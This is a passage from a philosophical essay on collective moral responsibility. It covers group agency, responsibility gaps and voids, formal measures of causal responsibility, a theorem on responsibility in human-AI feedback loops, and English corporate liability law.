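3. People could exploit this by setting up groups to do harmful things for which no individual would be much to blame.
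4. So when a group meets the three conditions, we should hold it responsible too, and not only its members.

The fourth step needs the three conditions, because having too little blame to assign to people doesn't make something else a suitable target for blame. List points out that a hurricane isn't responsible for the enormous damage it causes just because people bear little responsibility for it. He also imagines an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians causing a stampede in a town centre, although neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong. He thinks this is simply a misfortune.

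The philosopher Hein Duijf suggested to List that if a theory of responsibility leaves blame unassigned where blame seems due, we have some reason to revise the theory. But we could do that by setting stricter standards for individuals, or by giving up the belief that more blame was due, instead of also blaming the group.

Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap. List borrows Johannes Himmelreich's definition, on which a gap occurs when something that can act but isn't itself responsible does harm, nobody else is fully responsible for that harm, and a normal person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. On this definition, the deaths in the hospital leave no gap if natural selection isn't an agent at all, however little blame the doctors deserve. Whether the famine leaves one depends on whether the market is at least a minimal agent. Two people who agree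 on all the facts about the traders could therefore still disagree about whether the famine leaves a responsibility gap or is only a misfortune.

### Can blame train a group?

Pettit also defends blaming some groups that don't yet meet the conditions for responsibility. Parents treat children as if they were already responsible, partly because this helps them become responsible. Pettit thinks we can likewise hold a loosely organised group responsible to encourage its members to set up procedures for judging and controlling what it does. He applies this even to nations, which he regards as group agents at an early stage of development. List would put similar pressure on powerful organisations through licensing. He argues that if the ferry company couldn't meet the conditions, the authorities should never have allowed it to run ferries.

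The argument justifies blaming by its results, so it doesn't show that an untrained group deserves blame. It also requires someone who can understand the complaint and act on it. When people criticise a ferry company, its directors can read the criticism and change how crews report faults. Pettit calls such a group "conversable", meaning that we can reason with it and ask it to justify itself.

No one can reason with a market or with natural selection. We can still change what such a process produces by attaching penalties to some variants, which affects which ones spread. Suppose factories can clean their waste for $10 a tonne or dump it openly and pay a fine of $15. They can also dump it at night for $4, with a one-in-ten chance of the same fine, which makes the average cost $5.50. If the cheapest factories grow and others copy them, night dumping will spread, because the fine has made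 concealment cheaper than either cleaning or open dumping.

The directors of a single factory could make the same calculation and also decide to dump waste at night. But someone could persuade them to stop, even at a higher cost, by pointing out that the waste is poisoning people downstream. That argument affects competition among factories only if it changes what directors, customers or legislators do.

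Those people might respond to public anger by founding an industry association with the power to inspect factories and expel members. Blame would have helped to create a group that could be responsible for its later decisions. The earlier competition still wouldn't be responsible for the poisoned river, because no person or group at that time could judge the dumping on behalf of the whole industry.

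### Are a group's intentions only "as if"?

In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) rejects group blame even for well-organised firms. He argues that individual members are always causally responsible for anything a corporation does, and that corporations only ever have "as if" intentions. He also traces a central argument for corporate moral agency to a mistake that derives from the fallacy of division, the assumption that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that a choir is an extra source of sound alongside its singers because it is louder than any of them.

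List accepts that a group can't act unless its members do, but he denies that this makes the members the agents of the group's acts. A person can't lift a cup without their cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, yet we say that the person lifted it. One objection is that a group's members, unlike a cerebellum, are themselves agents. List replies that even if an agent did the cerebellum's job, the person would still be the one lifting the cup.

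That seems right, but we would also want to blame the agent inside if it could see that the cup contained poison and was meant for someone else, and could have refused to help. The analogy supports blaming the firm, but it doesn't excuse any employee.

The philosopher Raimo Tuomela replies more directly to the "as if" objection. He agrees that group agents have no intrinsic mental states and no experiences like those of their members, but he thinks that a group can act intentionally in a functional sense and that we can hold it morally responsible for what it does. On this view, an intention matters for blame because it guides action and responds to reasons. The ferry company's plan to sail on schedule could guide hundreds of people, and the directors could revise it when someone pointed out a danger. Velasquez, who thinks that only conscious minds have real intentions, would need to explain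 why blame requires anything more.

### Does a group have purposes of its own?

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, raise another objection that doesn't depend on whether groups have real intentions. They argue that a responsible agent must be autonomous, and that groups aren't, because people create a group to serve their own purposes and design its decision procedure. Even when a group reaches a conclusion that its members reject, it does so because they wanted a procedure that could do this. The group then acts only through members who keep control over their own parts. So Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that ultimate responsibility lies with the members.

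Control over a procedure is different from control over its results. *Group Responsibility and Historicism* (Collins and de Haan, 2023) describes a company that has long put its workers' safety first. The company goes into administration, and the administrator makes its production committee vote on each proposal separately. The committee votes to cut safety engineers' hours, delay maintenance and raise output. Together, these measures lead to an accident that kills several workers. As in the discursive dilemma, each measure has a majority, but no member supports all three. Each member controls their own vote, but it doesn't follow that any of them controls the result.

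Hakli and Mäkelä grant that engineers might one day build a robot that has every mental capacity of a responsible person and can act without constant human control. But they think its history would still keep it from being responsible, because other people gave it its values. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean secretly has a philosopher called Beth brainwashed so that she will work as hard as her colleague Ann. Afterwards, Ann and Beth have the same values and reason about them in the same way, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous, because Beth's values came from manipulation. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot that learns is in a similar position to Beth, since it needs some built-in goal to learn anything and can't get rid of that goal.

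This argument is hard to accept without also excusing human beings. Natural selection gave us hunger, fear and the wish to avoid pain before we could reflect on them, and we can't discard them at will. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that what matters is the kind of process that shaped an agent, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than like growing up. But they also say that compelled values needn't come from an agent, so they need to explain why natural selection doesn't compromise our autonomy the way programming compromises a robot's.

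Collins and de Haan accept that history matters but think organisations can be responsible even when others shaped their values. They propose two ways in which a history of manipulation can excuse an agent:

- The agent took every precaution against manipulation that one could reasonably expect, and the manipulation directly caused the action anyway.
- The manipulation bypassed the agent's deliberation and also determined how it would carry out the action.

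Beth has both excuses because she had no reason to expect brainwashing and it was thorough enough to fix what she would do. Companies usually have neither excuse. They know that owners, managers and competitors will try to influence them, so they can protect their commitments in advance. In the safety case, the company could have written worker safety into its constitution. Companies also deliberate about how to pursue the goals others give them. A new phone company may be unable to profit without some minerals whose sale funds violence, but it still decides which minerals to buy and for which phones.

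The phone company is a better example than the safety case, where the imposed voting rule left nobody to consider the three measures together. Collins and de Haan start from the judgment that organisations like these are responsible and adjust the theory to fit, so their argument won't persuade anyone who rejects that judgment. The argument does show that people who accept the judgment can still hold that an agent's history matters.

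Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right about firms, their conclusion doesn't carry over easily to markets. They pass responsibility from the group to members who gave it a purpose and a way of making decisions. The grain traders didn't give the market a purpose, and many of them may never have met.

### Blaming strangers for failing to organise

In a 1970 paper, the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act. In one of her examples, strangers find a man trapped and bleeding under a collapsed building. They could free him by working together, but they disagree about how to do it, and he dies. If the best method wasn't obvious, we can't blame them for failing to use it, but we can blame them for not forming a group that could decide, because it was obvious that they had to agree on some method.

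Held's argument can apply to a selection process. Suppose twelve crews fish the same lake, with no leader and no association. Crews with finer nets catch more and earn more, so the others copy them, until the nets catch so many young fish that the stock collapses. If the crews met every morning, saw that the catch was falling and could easily have agreed on a minimum mesh size, the argument gives good reason to blame them for not doing so. It is much weaker for 5,000 crews from several countries who share no language and have no way to enforce an agreement. A single crew that switched to a wider mesh would lose income and save very few fish.

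Schmid also thinks that strangers who failed to team up can rightly be blamed if they have the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. He considers such knowledge more central to collective agency than organisation. The twelve crews could have this knowledge before anyone founded an association. Soldiers fighting on opposite sides in Gorongosa are unlikely to have thought of the tusked elephants as something they should protect together.

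Held's argument doesn't make the process responsible, though. As List notes, she sharply distinguished random collections from organised groups. An organised group has a method of making decisions as well as members, so its responsibility doesn't automatically pass to each of them. A random collection is just its members, so if it is responsible, each of them is too. When we blame the fishing crews for not organising, we are blaming the twelve crews, not the competition that spread the finer nets.

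### Must a responsible agent be able to feel guilt?

We usually want wrongdoers to feel guilty, and a firm may be unable to feel anything. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, describes a similar consensus that robots can't be responsible because they lack features such as consciousness and empathy. Two arguments could support the same view of groups. Robert Sparrow, whose work Hakli and Mäkelä discuss, argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could in principle reward or punish it, which is difficult if it can't suffer. Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can understand moral wrongness without having certain feelings.

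Sparrow's argument depends on what we want blame to achieve. If its purpose is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, blaming a company that can't suffer makes no sense. But people who blame a company usually want it to admit what it did, compensate the victims and change its ways, and a company can do all of that without feeling anything. Requiring guilt would also let off the worst offenders. Collins and de Haan make a related point about the theory that agents are responsible only if they have come to see themselves as fair targets of blame. Many organisations, including some that do the most harm, have financial reasons never to see themselves that way.

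Rodogno's argument is harder to answer, because a company that doesn't understand why deaths are bad would fail Pettit's second condition. But companies may be able to rely on their members for this understanding. Members of an ethics committee can be horrified by a report of unsafe ferries, and their horror can lead the company to cancel sailings. List accepts that a group's ability to respond to moral reasons may derive from its members, but he thinks what matters is whether the group as a whole responds. The grain traders have feelings too, but their market has no procedure through which those feelings could stop the shipments.

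### Could a group be conscious?

Some philosophers think we should be less sure that groups feel nothing. Eric Schwitzgebel's "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015) addresses materialists, who believe that conscious beings are made entirely of ordinary matter. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious and that intelligent aliens could be, even if their bodies were very different from ours. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens whose heads contain millions of insects instead of neurons. If these aliens talked, planned and responded to the world as we do, it would seem prejudiced to deny that they were conscious just because their parts were small animals.

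The United States also consists of many separate creatures that exchange huge amounts of information. It reacts to threats, pursues goals and keeps track of its own condition, for instance through a census. Schwitzgebel therefore argued that materialists should take seriously the possibility that it has its own stream of experience, in addition to those of its citizens. He didn't claim to have proved this. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd could treat it as a reason to doubt materialism, or look for a principled difference between the country and a rabbit's brain.

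In "What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?" (2018), List tentatively argued that group agents lack consciousness. He drew on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a single whole. The billions of neurons in a person's brain affect each other constantly, whereas the members of a company exchange comparatively little information through meetings and messages. Under the theory, when two systems overlap, only the more integrated one is conscious, so a company isn't conscious if each employee's brain is more integrated than the company.

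The theory is controversial, and its rule about overlapping systems strangely implies that if a company became slightly more integrated than its employees' brains, the employees would lose consciousness, even if they kept working and talking as before. A better reason to doubt that companies are conscious is that they are less integrated than brains. This reason applies even more strongly to natural selection, since bare RNA molecules can undergo selection without exchanging any signals.

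Whether a group is conscious matters more for how we should treat it than for whether we can blame it. A newborn baby isn't responsible for anything, but its interests count because it can suffer. A company might be able to answer for its decisions yet have no experiences that could go well or badly for it. In *Group Responsibility*, List asks whether being responsible entitles groups to rights of their own and gives a qualified no. Companies do need some legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, but List justifies these by the useful things companies do with them.

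Dissolving the ferry company could harm its staff, customers and shareholders, but it could harm the company itself only if the company was conscious. In that case, dissolving it might have been more like killing someone, and the authorities would have needed a stronger justification. Neither a swarm in a school wall nor any of its bees deserves blame, but that doesn't settle how we may treat them. If bees can suffer, someone who burns the nest when a beekeeper could have moved it may be wronging them.

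## How is responsibility divided among the people involved?

If a market or an evolving population can't deserve blame, any blame must fall on the people whose actions drive it, but often each of them has an excuse. Suppose 1,000 doctors in a region prescribe antibiotics for colds, which antibiotics don't cure. The drugs kill ordinary bacteria in patients and leave resistant ones to multiply. After some years a resistant strain is common, and people die of it. One doctor's prescriptions made almost no difference, and if she had refused, many of her patients would have gone to a colleague. She may also have meant well, since she couldn't always tell a cold from a bacterial infection.

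So many officials contribute to a policy in the modern state that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everyone collectively. Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each person separately by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly.

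### Two tests for causing a joint result

Under the simplest causal test, a person caused the harm only if it would not have happened without them. None of the 1,000 doctors meets this test, because the strain would have spread even if any one of them had not overprescribed. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees use a weaker test from legal theory, known as NESS. An act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning that some group of conditions that actually held was enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act. Suppose the strain becomes common if at least 600 doctors overprescribe, and all 1,000 do. Any one doctor and 599 others make up a sufficient set, but the 599 alone do not, so every doctor is a cause.

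The test gives only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a scale. Count the smallest number of other things, *k*, that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person's act. The degree of responsibility is then:

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive without any other vote changing (*k* = 0), so each winning voter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter's switch could change the result (*k* = 5), so each voter scores 1/6. Anyone who did not cause the outcome scores 0.

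| Case | Changes needed first (*k*) | Degree for each contributor | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 1,001–0 vote | 500 | 1/501 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 doctors, 600 needed | 400 | 1/401 | 2.49 |

The last column shows that these degrees of responsibility aren't shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that although they lie between 0 and 1, they don't behave like probabilities.

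They aren't degrees of blame either. Suppose a voter in the 6–5 majority persuades all five opponents to join her. Her degree falls from 1 to 1/6, although she has done more to bring about the result. The lower degree makes sense as a measure of how much depended on her vote, but persuading the others shouldn't make her less guilty.

Knowledge also matters. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. But before firing, each had a one-in-ten chance of being the killer, so each has a "degree of blame" of 1/10. This is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew or, in some legal settings, ought to have known. It deliberately leaves out people's intentions and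 the alternatives they had, so it isn't a measure of moral blame, and a marksman forced at gunpoint to fire gets the same 1/10 as a volunteer.

A causal measure can also depend on assumptions about how people ought to behave. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, simulated pedestrians and a robot moving on a grid. They measured how much a group of these agents restricted another's possible moves, compared with what would have happened if the group had followed a standard course of action, which was to stay put. In one case, the robot and a pedestrian blocked the same two moves of a third party. Removing only one of them freed no moves, so each scored zero individually, but the pair had a positive score. If the standard course of action had been to keep walking at a normal speed, the same movements could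 have produced different scores.

### When is nobody responsible?

Under one definition, from *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), a person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, they could have prevented it whatever the others did. The paper's first example is a missile launch that needs the American president's order and then two officers turning their keys simultaneously. If the missiles fly, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped the launch. If the country needs to retaliate and no missile flies, nobody is responsible, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch. Rules that require everyone's agreement therefore make it easier to assign responsibility for acting than for failing to act. Similarly, if fishing crews need a unanimous agreement to save their stock and don't reach one, no crew is responsible under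 this definition, because none could have guaranteed the agreement.

Naumov and Tao prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone knows what has happened so far has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In an elected dictatorship, however events unfold, there is some point at which one person could settle the matter either way. Most selection processes have no such point. No doctor could have decided alone whether the strain would spread, so by this standard nobody is responsible for its spread.

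However, this standard is very demanding. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, describe three factories and three lakes. Factory 1 must dump its waste in Lake A or B, factory 2 in B or C, and factory 3 in C or A. If two loads go into the same lake, its fish die. When the factories choose at the same time, none can guarantee that all the fish survive, so under this standard none is responsible if some die.

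Suppose instead that the factories choose in order. Six of the eight possible sequences of choices kill fish. In two of those six, factory 3 is responsible because it could still have saved the fish when its turn came. No factory is responsible in the other four. For example, if factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses C, factory 3 must ruin one lake or the other. Factory 2 made the harm unavoidable, but it isn't responsible under the definition, because choosing B would have left the result up to factory 3. Most of us would still blame factory 2 if it knew what it was doing. Mohsen and Naumov treat this as a different form of responsibility.

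The example also shows that how people divide control can create a gap. If one company owns factories 2 and 3, it can save the fish whatever factory 1 does, so it is responsible for all six bad results. If one company instead owned factories 1 and 2, the gap would remain. Mohsen and Naumov also look for arrangements in which several parties are responsible for every harm, so that each is a safeguard against the others' mistakes. They prove that if some division of control makes at least *k* parties responsible for every harm, then a division among exactly *k* parties can do so too.

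When several people are responsible, it can become unclear who must answer for what. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, show that two people can avoid this only if one of them decides alone. Larger groups have to choose someone to decide alone. A process without a central decider will therefore tend to leave either no one or several people responsible.

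### Doing less harm than one could have done

Braham and van Hees set a weaker standard for responsibility, which doesn't require that the person could have prevented the outcome. Someone is responsible for a feature of an outcome if they were a capable agent, their act was a cause of that feature under the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

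In the earlier example, three factories choose at the same time. If factory 1 thinks the others are equally likely to pick either of their lakes, fish will die 75% of the time whichever lake it chooses. It has no better option, so it isn't responsible. But if it knows that factory 2 uses Lake B nine times out of ten, fish will die 55% of the time if it dumps in Lake A and 95% of the time if it dumps in Lake B. If it then picks B and fish die, it is responsible. By the same reasoning, a doctor who could have sent patients with colds home without antibiotics is responsible for contributing to the resistant strain, even though the strain would have spread anyway.

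Responsibility voids, in which nobody is responsible, are rarer on this account. Braham and van Hees argued in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that earlier writers had been too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility. They point out that the members in the discursive dilemma, who Pettit thought might all be blameless for the group's verdict, could have voted strategically to block it. There is a void only if we think it would be wrong for them to vote against their honest opinion. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that voids can't arise in procedures that reach a verdict by applying set criteria if the decision rule is monotonic, which roughly means that extra support for a criterion can't count against the verdict.

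Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure with no voids and no dictator must sometimes fragment responsibility, so that people answer for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee's vote ends in a three-way tie between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice are theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The chair, who voted for Ben, breaks the tie in his favour. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man, but not of a theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

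Braham and van Hees accept fragmentation as the lesser evil, though they worry that it makes responsibility unclear and lets people argue about who owes more. This seems less of a problem in a selection process, since the people involved usually have different roles. A soldier in Gorongosa might answer only for the elephants he shot, an officer only for ordering the hunt, and a trader only for paying for the tusks.

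### Competition and cooperation

Duijf defines a responsibility void as a case in which a group is morally responsible for something although none of its members is. He argues that voids depend on whether people are right to reason as individuals or as members of a team. On his account, competition produces no void. If people are justified in competing, they don't form a group that could be responsible. If they compete when they should have cooperated, those who competed are to blame.

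Cooperation can create a responsibility void, in which a group is responsible for an outcome but no member is. Suppose two footballers attack the goal, and either side of the pitch would do equally well. One passes to the left because she expects her teammate to run left, but he runs right because he expects the pass there. The team fails, but neither player made a mistake that we can point to. Duijf thinks the team may be responsible for the failure although neither player is. An agreement or a well-known custom about which side to use would remove the void, because a player who ignored it would be at fault.

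Most selection processes are competitive, so Duijf's argument implies that they leave no voids. If the grain traders were justified in competing, the argument implies that no blame is missing for the deaths in the famine, but it doesn't identify anyone to blame. The second possibility, which covers the twelve fishing crews that could easily have agreed on a wider mesh, is more useful in practice. The hard question is when competition stops being justified, which the definition of a void can't settle.

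Writers also use "gap" for a milder problem, the kind of shortfall Pettit saw in the ferry disaster. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) discusses the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as another possible case.

### Responsibility without fault

In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi proposes assigning responsibility in these cases without looking for fault. He considers networks of people, programs and teams whose individual actions are morally neutral but add up to something good or bad. He argues that every agent who causally contributed is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. His method is to identify the harm, find the network that caused it, make each member fully responsible, and change the incentives and rules until the harm stops. This resembles training an artificial neural network, in which an error in the output leads to adjustments all the way back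 through the network. Floridi requires only that the members can regulate their own behaviour, interact and learn.

Two Dutch court cases illustrate the idea and its limits. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948, the Supreme Court held that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily end the violation by dropping back. The rules for one river allowed up to three boats to moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the same court held in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to move.

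Floridi accepts that it is sometimes unfair to make people answer for harm that they didn't intend and perhaps couldn't avoid, and he calls such responsibility tragic. In other cases, he says, people know the rule in advance, as Dutch cyclists do, and the rule exists to prevent harm, not to blame or punish anyone. He admits that such a rule could make people too cautious. If using a common pasture even once made someone fully responsible for ruining it, nobody would use it.

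In his second reply, he concedes the main objection, that this is liability and not blame. A rule can be worth having because it makes people careful, but that doesn't show that everyone it catches did wrong. The boats raise another difficulty. The first three crews escape responsibility because they could do little about the fourth boat, so the court was applying a test of control, which ordinary theories of blame also use. Advance notice won't help people who lack control. If 5,000 fishing crews are told that each is fully responsible for the lake, each has a strong reason to stop fishing but still can't save the stock alone.

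The political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished blame from other duties. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when the owner redevelops the building. Cheap flats are far from her job, so she needs a car, and after paying for it she can't afford the deposit on a new home. The landlords, the agents and her employer all follow normal rules, and nobody in particular has wronged her. Young still thinks Sandy's situation is unjust, and that everyone who takes part in the housing market has a duty to work with others to change the arrangements that put people at risk of homelessness.

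This duty concerns what people should do from now on, and a person can have it without having done anything blameworthy. It is shared, and people can carry it out only together. How much someone should do depends on their power to change things, how much they benefit from the current arrangement, how much they stand to gain from change, and whether they can draw on an existing organisation. In the case of antibiotics, a medical association, which can write prescribing guidelines, would have a greater duty than a country doctor with forty patients.

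Young didn't want people to blame one another for past failures to take up such duties, since she thought blame makes them defensive. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that a duty means little if nobody is at fault for ignoring it year after year. Nussbaum seems right. A medical association that knows about resistance and does nothing for ten years deserves criticism for that inaction, even if it was blameless at the start.

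### The accountability theorem

In April 2026, a theorem appeared that seems to show that blame must sometimes run short, however carefully we divide it. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, study groups of people and AI systems that influence one another. They ask whether we can divide responsibility for every type of outcome among the members in a way that satisfies four axioms:

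- **Attributability.** Only members who affected the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability Bound.** A member's share can't exceed the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome.
- **Non-Vacuity.** At least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The trouble comes from feedback loops that contain at least one person and one machine. A doctor reads a program's recommendation, for example, and her response changes what the program recommends next. Each machine has a "compound autonomy", which multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy among the machines in such loops, and let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes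 depend only on the members of this loop, and that none of them can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. The largest total that they can divide among themselves is therefore:

$$n\,(1-\Lambda)$$

Each of the *n* members of a loop can take at most 1 − Λ of the responsibility, so together they can take at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires this total to be at least 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold called the "accountability horizon". For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can take at most 30%, which makes 90% in total and leaves 10% that nobody can take.

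None of the paper's three worked examples crosses the horizon. In a hospital with three AI programs, Λ is 0.175. In a trading firm it is 0.621, just below the threshold, and a moderate increase in the machines' autonomy would take it across. In the third example, officials review the programs' work without feeding anything back in the same round, so there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested 3,000 artificial systems, and all of them fitted the formula. They note that this tests the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real organisations.

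### Where the theorem goes wrong

The cap on foresight doesn't follow from the argument for it. The proof limits how much information a member has about what the machines will do, but people can often foresee an outcome without that information. If a harm happens 95% of the time, anyone who knows this can foresee it with 95% confidence, even if they know nothing about the machines' reasoning. With Λ at 0.7, the theorem would cap that person's foresight at 30%. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the final cap leaves it out.

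Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a satisfactory division always exists below the horizon, but their proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. Three members who could each foresee an outcome with a probability of 0.2 have a total of only 0.6, however little autonomy the machines have.

If shares of responsibility must add up to 1 and each person's foresight caps their share, then three people with 30% foresight each will leave 10% of the responsibility unassigned. The same is true of three managers without a computer, so the conflict comes from the axioms rather than from machines or feedback loops.

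The Foreseeability Bound is the first principle to give up. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing she has a 1% chance of hitting someone, and kills a pedestrian. The bound would limit her to 1% of the responsibility for the death. But she only had to be able to foresee a serious risk to be blamed, and since she could, the low probability doesn't excuse her from the other 99%.

Completeness is also doubtful because it treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that one person's share can grow only if another's shrinks. But if two people each deliberately give a man a fatal dose of poison, each is fully responsible for his murder. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote, rather than 1. Even if we want shares that add up to 1, some harms may be bad luck, and it would be unjust to make people take all the blame for them.

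Tibebu and Shemtaga consider avoiding the impossibility by leaving part of the responsibility unassigned, reducing the machines' autonomy, or assigning shares to coalitions instead of individuals. The impossibility would disappear if Attributability required only that the group as a whole affected the outcome. They stress that audits and explanations can't help unless they also reduce the machines' autonomy. But the theorem doesn't rule out blaming an organised group, imposing liability without blame, or giving people duties of the kind Young describes.

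The theorem also has little bearing on anyone outside the loop, because its first step is that only members of the loop can affect the outcome. A manager who sets the machines' goal does affect it, so the argument gives no reason to excuse her.

### Answering for a criterion

The person who sets a selection criterion usually can't predict which variants will win. For example, a manager at a telephone sales company might rank sellers by the number of contracts they sign. Every month she dismisses the lowest-ranked sellers, and the best train the new hires. At first, 5% of the sellers mislead customers. If misleading methods spread 30% faster each month than honest ones, then by the replicator equation, 55% of the sellers will mislead customers after a year. The manager never told anyone to lie, and she couldn't have predicted which sellers would do it or which customers they would cheat.

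The manager didn't need to foresee the particular lie, because blame doesn't usually require someone to foresee the details. A drunk driver is to blame even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. If each call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of involving a serious lie, then 10,000 independent calls will almost certainly include at least one. But foreseeing that somebody will suffer somehow is too vague a basis for blame, since that is true of almost any pay scheme. A sensible test is whether the manager could foresee a kind of harm that she could have guarded against. She could have expected that some sellers would lie if lying paid and nobody checked, and she could have had someone listen to a sample of calls.

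*Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a dispute about what a person must know to be blameworthy. On the strictest view, she must be aware that what she is doing is wrong, all things considered. Others think it is enough that she believes the facts that make it wrong, or even that she is capable of becoming aware of them. A manager who knows about the lies but regards them as normal business escapes blame only on the strictest view. If she never considered that people might lie, she is to blame only on the last view, unless we can blame her for an earlier failure to think. Under the strictest view, people can avoid blame by not asking questions, which is a good reason to reject it for those who design contests for other people's jobs.

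Handing a decision to a process doesn't remove responsibility for it. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can settle an unpopular question herself or pass it to a three-person committee that votes by secret ballot. No committee member can determine the result alone, but the dean could have, so on their definition she is responsible for whatever the committee decides. Similarly, the sales manager could have chosen whom to dismiss by listening to calls. But the dean could have guaranteed either answer, whereas the manager could only have made lying less profitable. The manager's responsibility also doesn't reduce that of the sellers, who could have told the truth.

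Some results are of a kind that nobody expected. A farmer who breeds from the bull whose daughters give the most milk may also spread an inherited disease that nobody has yet described. He isn't to blame for the first sick calves, but if he keeps using the bull after noticing that they all descend from it, he is making a new choice with new knowledge. So people who run a selection process have a duty to check what it is producing, whether they chose the criterion or inherited it from a predecessor. The duty is heavier if the process works quickly or its effects are hard to reverse, because they may otherwise notice a problem too late.

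Profiting from a process is a weaker ground for blame than setting it up or running it, but some ways of profiting keep the process going. People who bought ivory from Gorongosa helped pay for the next hunt, and their demand helped make tusks dangerous to elephants. Buyers who knew where the ivory came from share the blame for the killing. They are much harder to blame for the rise in tusklessness, which few buyers could have expected. A photographer who later sold pictures of the tuskless elephants also profited, but she shares none of the blame because she contributed nothing to what happened. Her profit may still be a reason for her to give something towards protecting the herd.

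## How does the law assign liability when nobody decided?

A court has to rule for one side or the other, even when many people contributed to a harm and none of them decided on the result. Under some legal rules, the court looks for a person, or a combination of people, whose mind can count as the organisation's. Under others, it can make someone pay without asking whose decision it was.

### Finding a guilty mind

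Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as intention or knowledge. To convict a company of such a crime, English courts traditionally looked for a guilty person senior enough to count as the company itself, an approach called the identification doctrine.

The leading case began in September 1969, when a pensioner named Thomas Coane went to a Tesco supermarket to buy a packet of Radiant washing powder. A poster in the window offered it at 2 shillings and 11 pence, a shilling off the usual price. The shop had run out of reduced packets, and an assistant had filled the shelf with full-price ones the evening before without telling the manager. The manager had written "All special offers O.K." in his record book without checking the shelf. Coane had to pay the full price, and he complained to an inspector.

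In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), Tesco was charged with misleading customers about a price, which was an offence even if nobody meant to do it. The company had a defence if the offence was due to "another person" and it had taken all reasonable precautions. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager was another person rather than part of Tesco, and Tesco won. Lord Reid explained that when someone in control of a company acts, "his mind is the mind of the company". The people in control are normally the directors, the managing director and perhaps other senior officers, along with anyone to whom the board has given full discretion over part of its work. The manager had about 60 staff under him, but three levels of supervisors stood between him and the board.

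Hansard (1971) records an MP's complaint that nobody had expected a large firm to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers". Lord Reid had already answered a similar objection. He thought that a company that has done all it can to prevent an offence can't do any more, and that the manager could be prosecuted himself, just as a small shopkeeper could.

Lord Reid's answer works when there is a guilty person further down, but not when many people in a large company are each slightly at fault. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, the manslaughter prosecution of the ferry company failed in 1990 because prosecutors couldn't show that anyone senior enough was personally guilty. In 2007, Parliament created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends on how senior management organised the company's activities.

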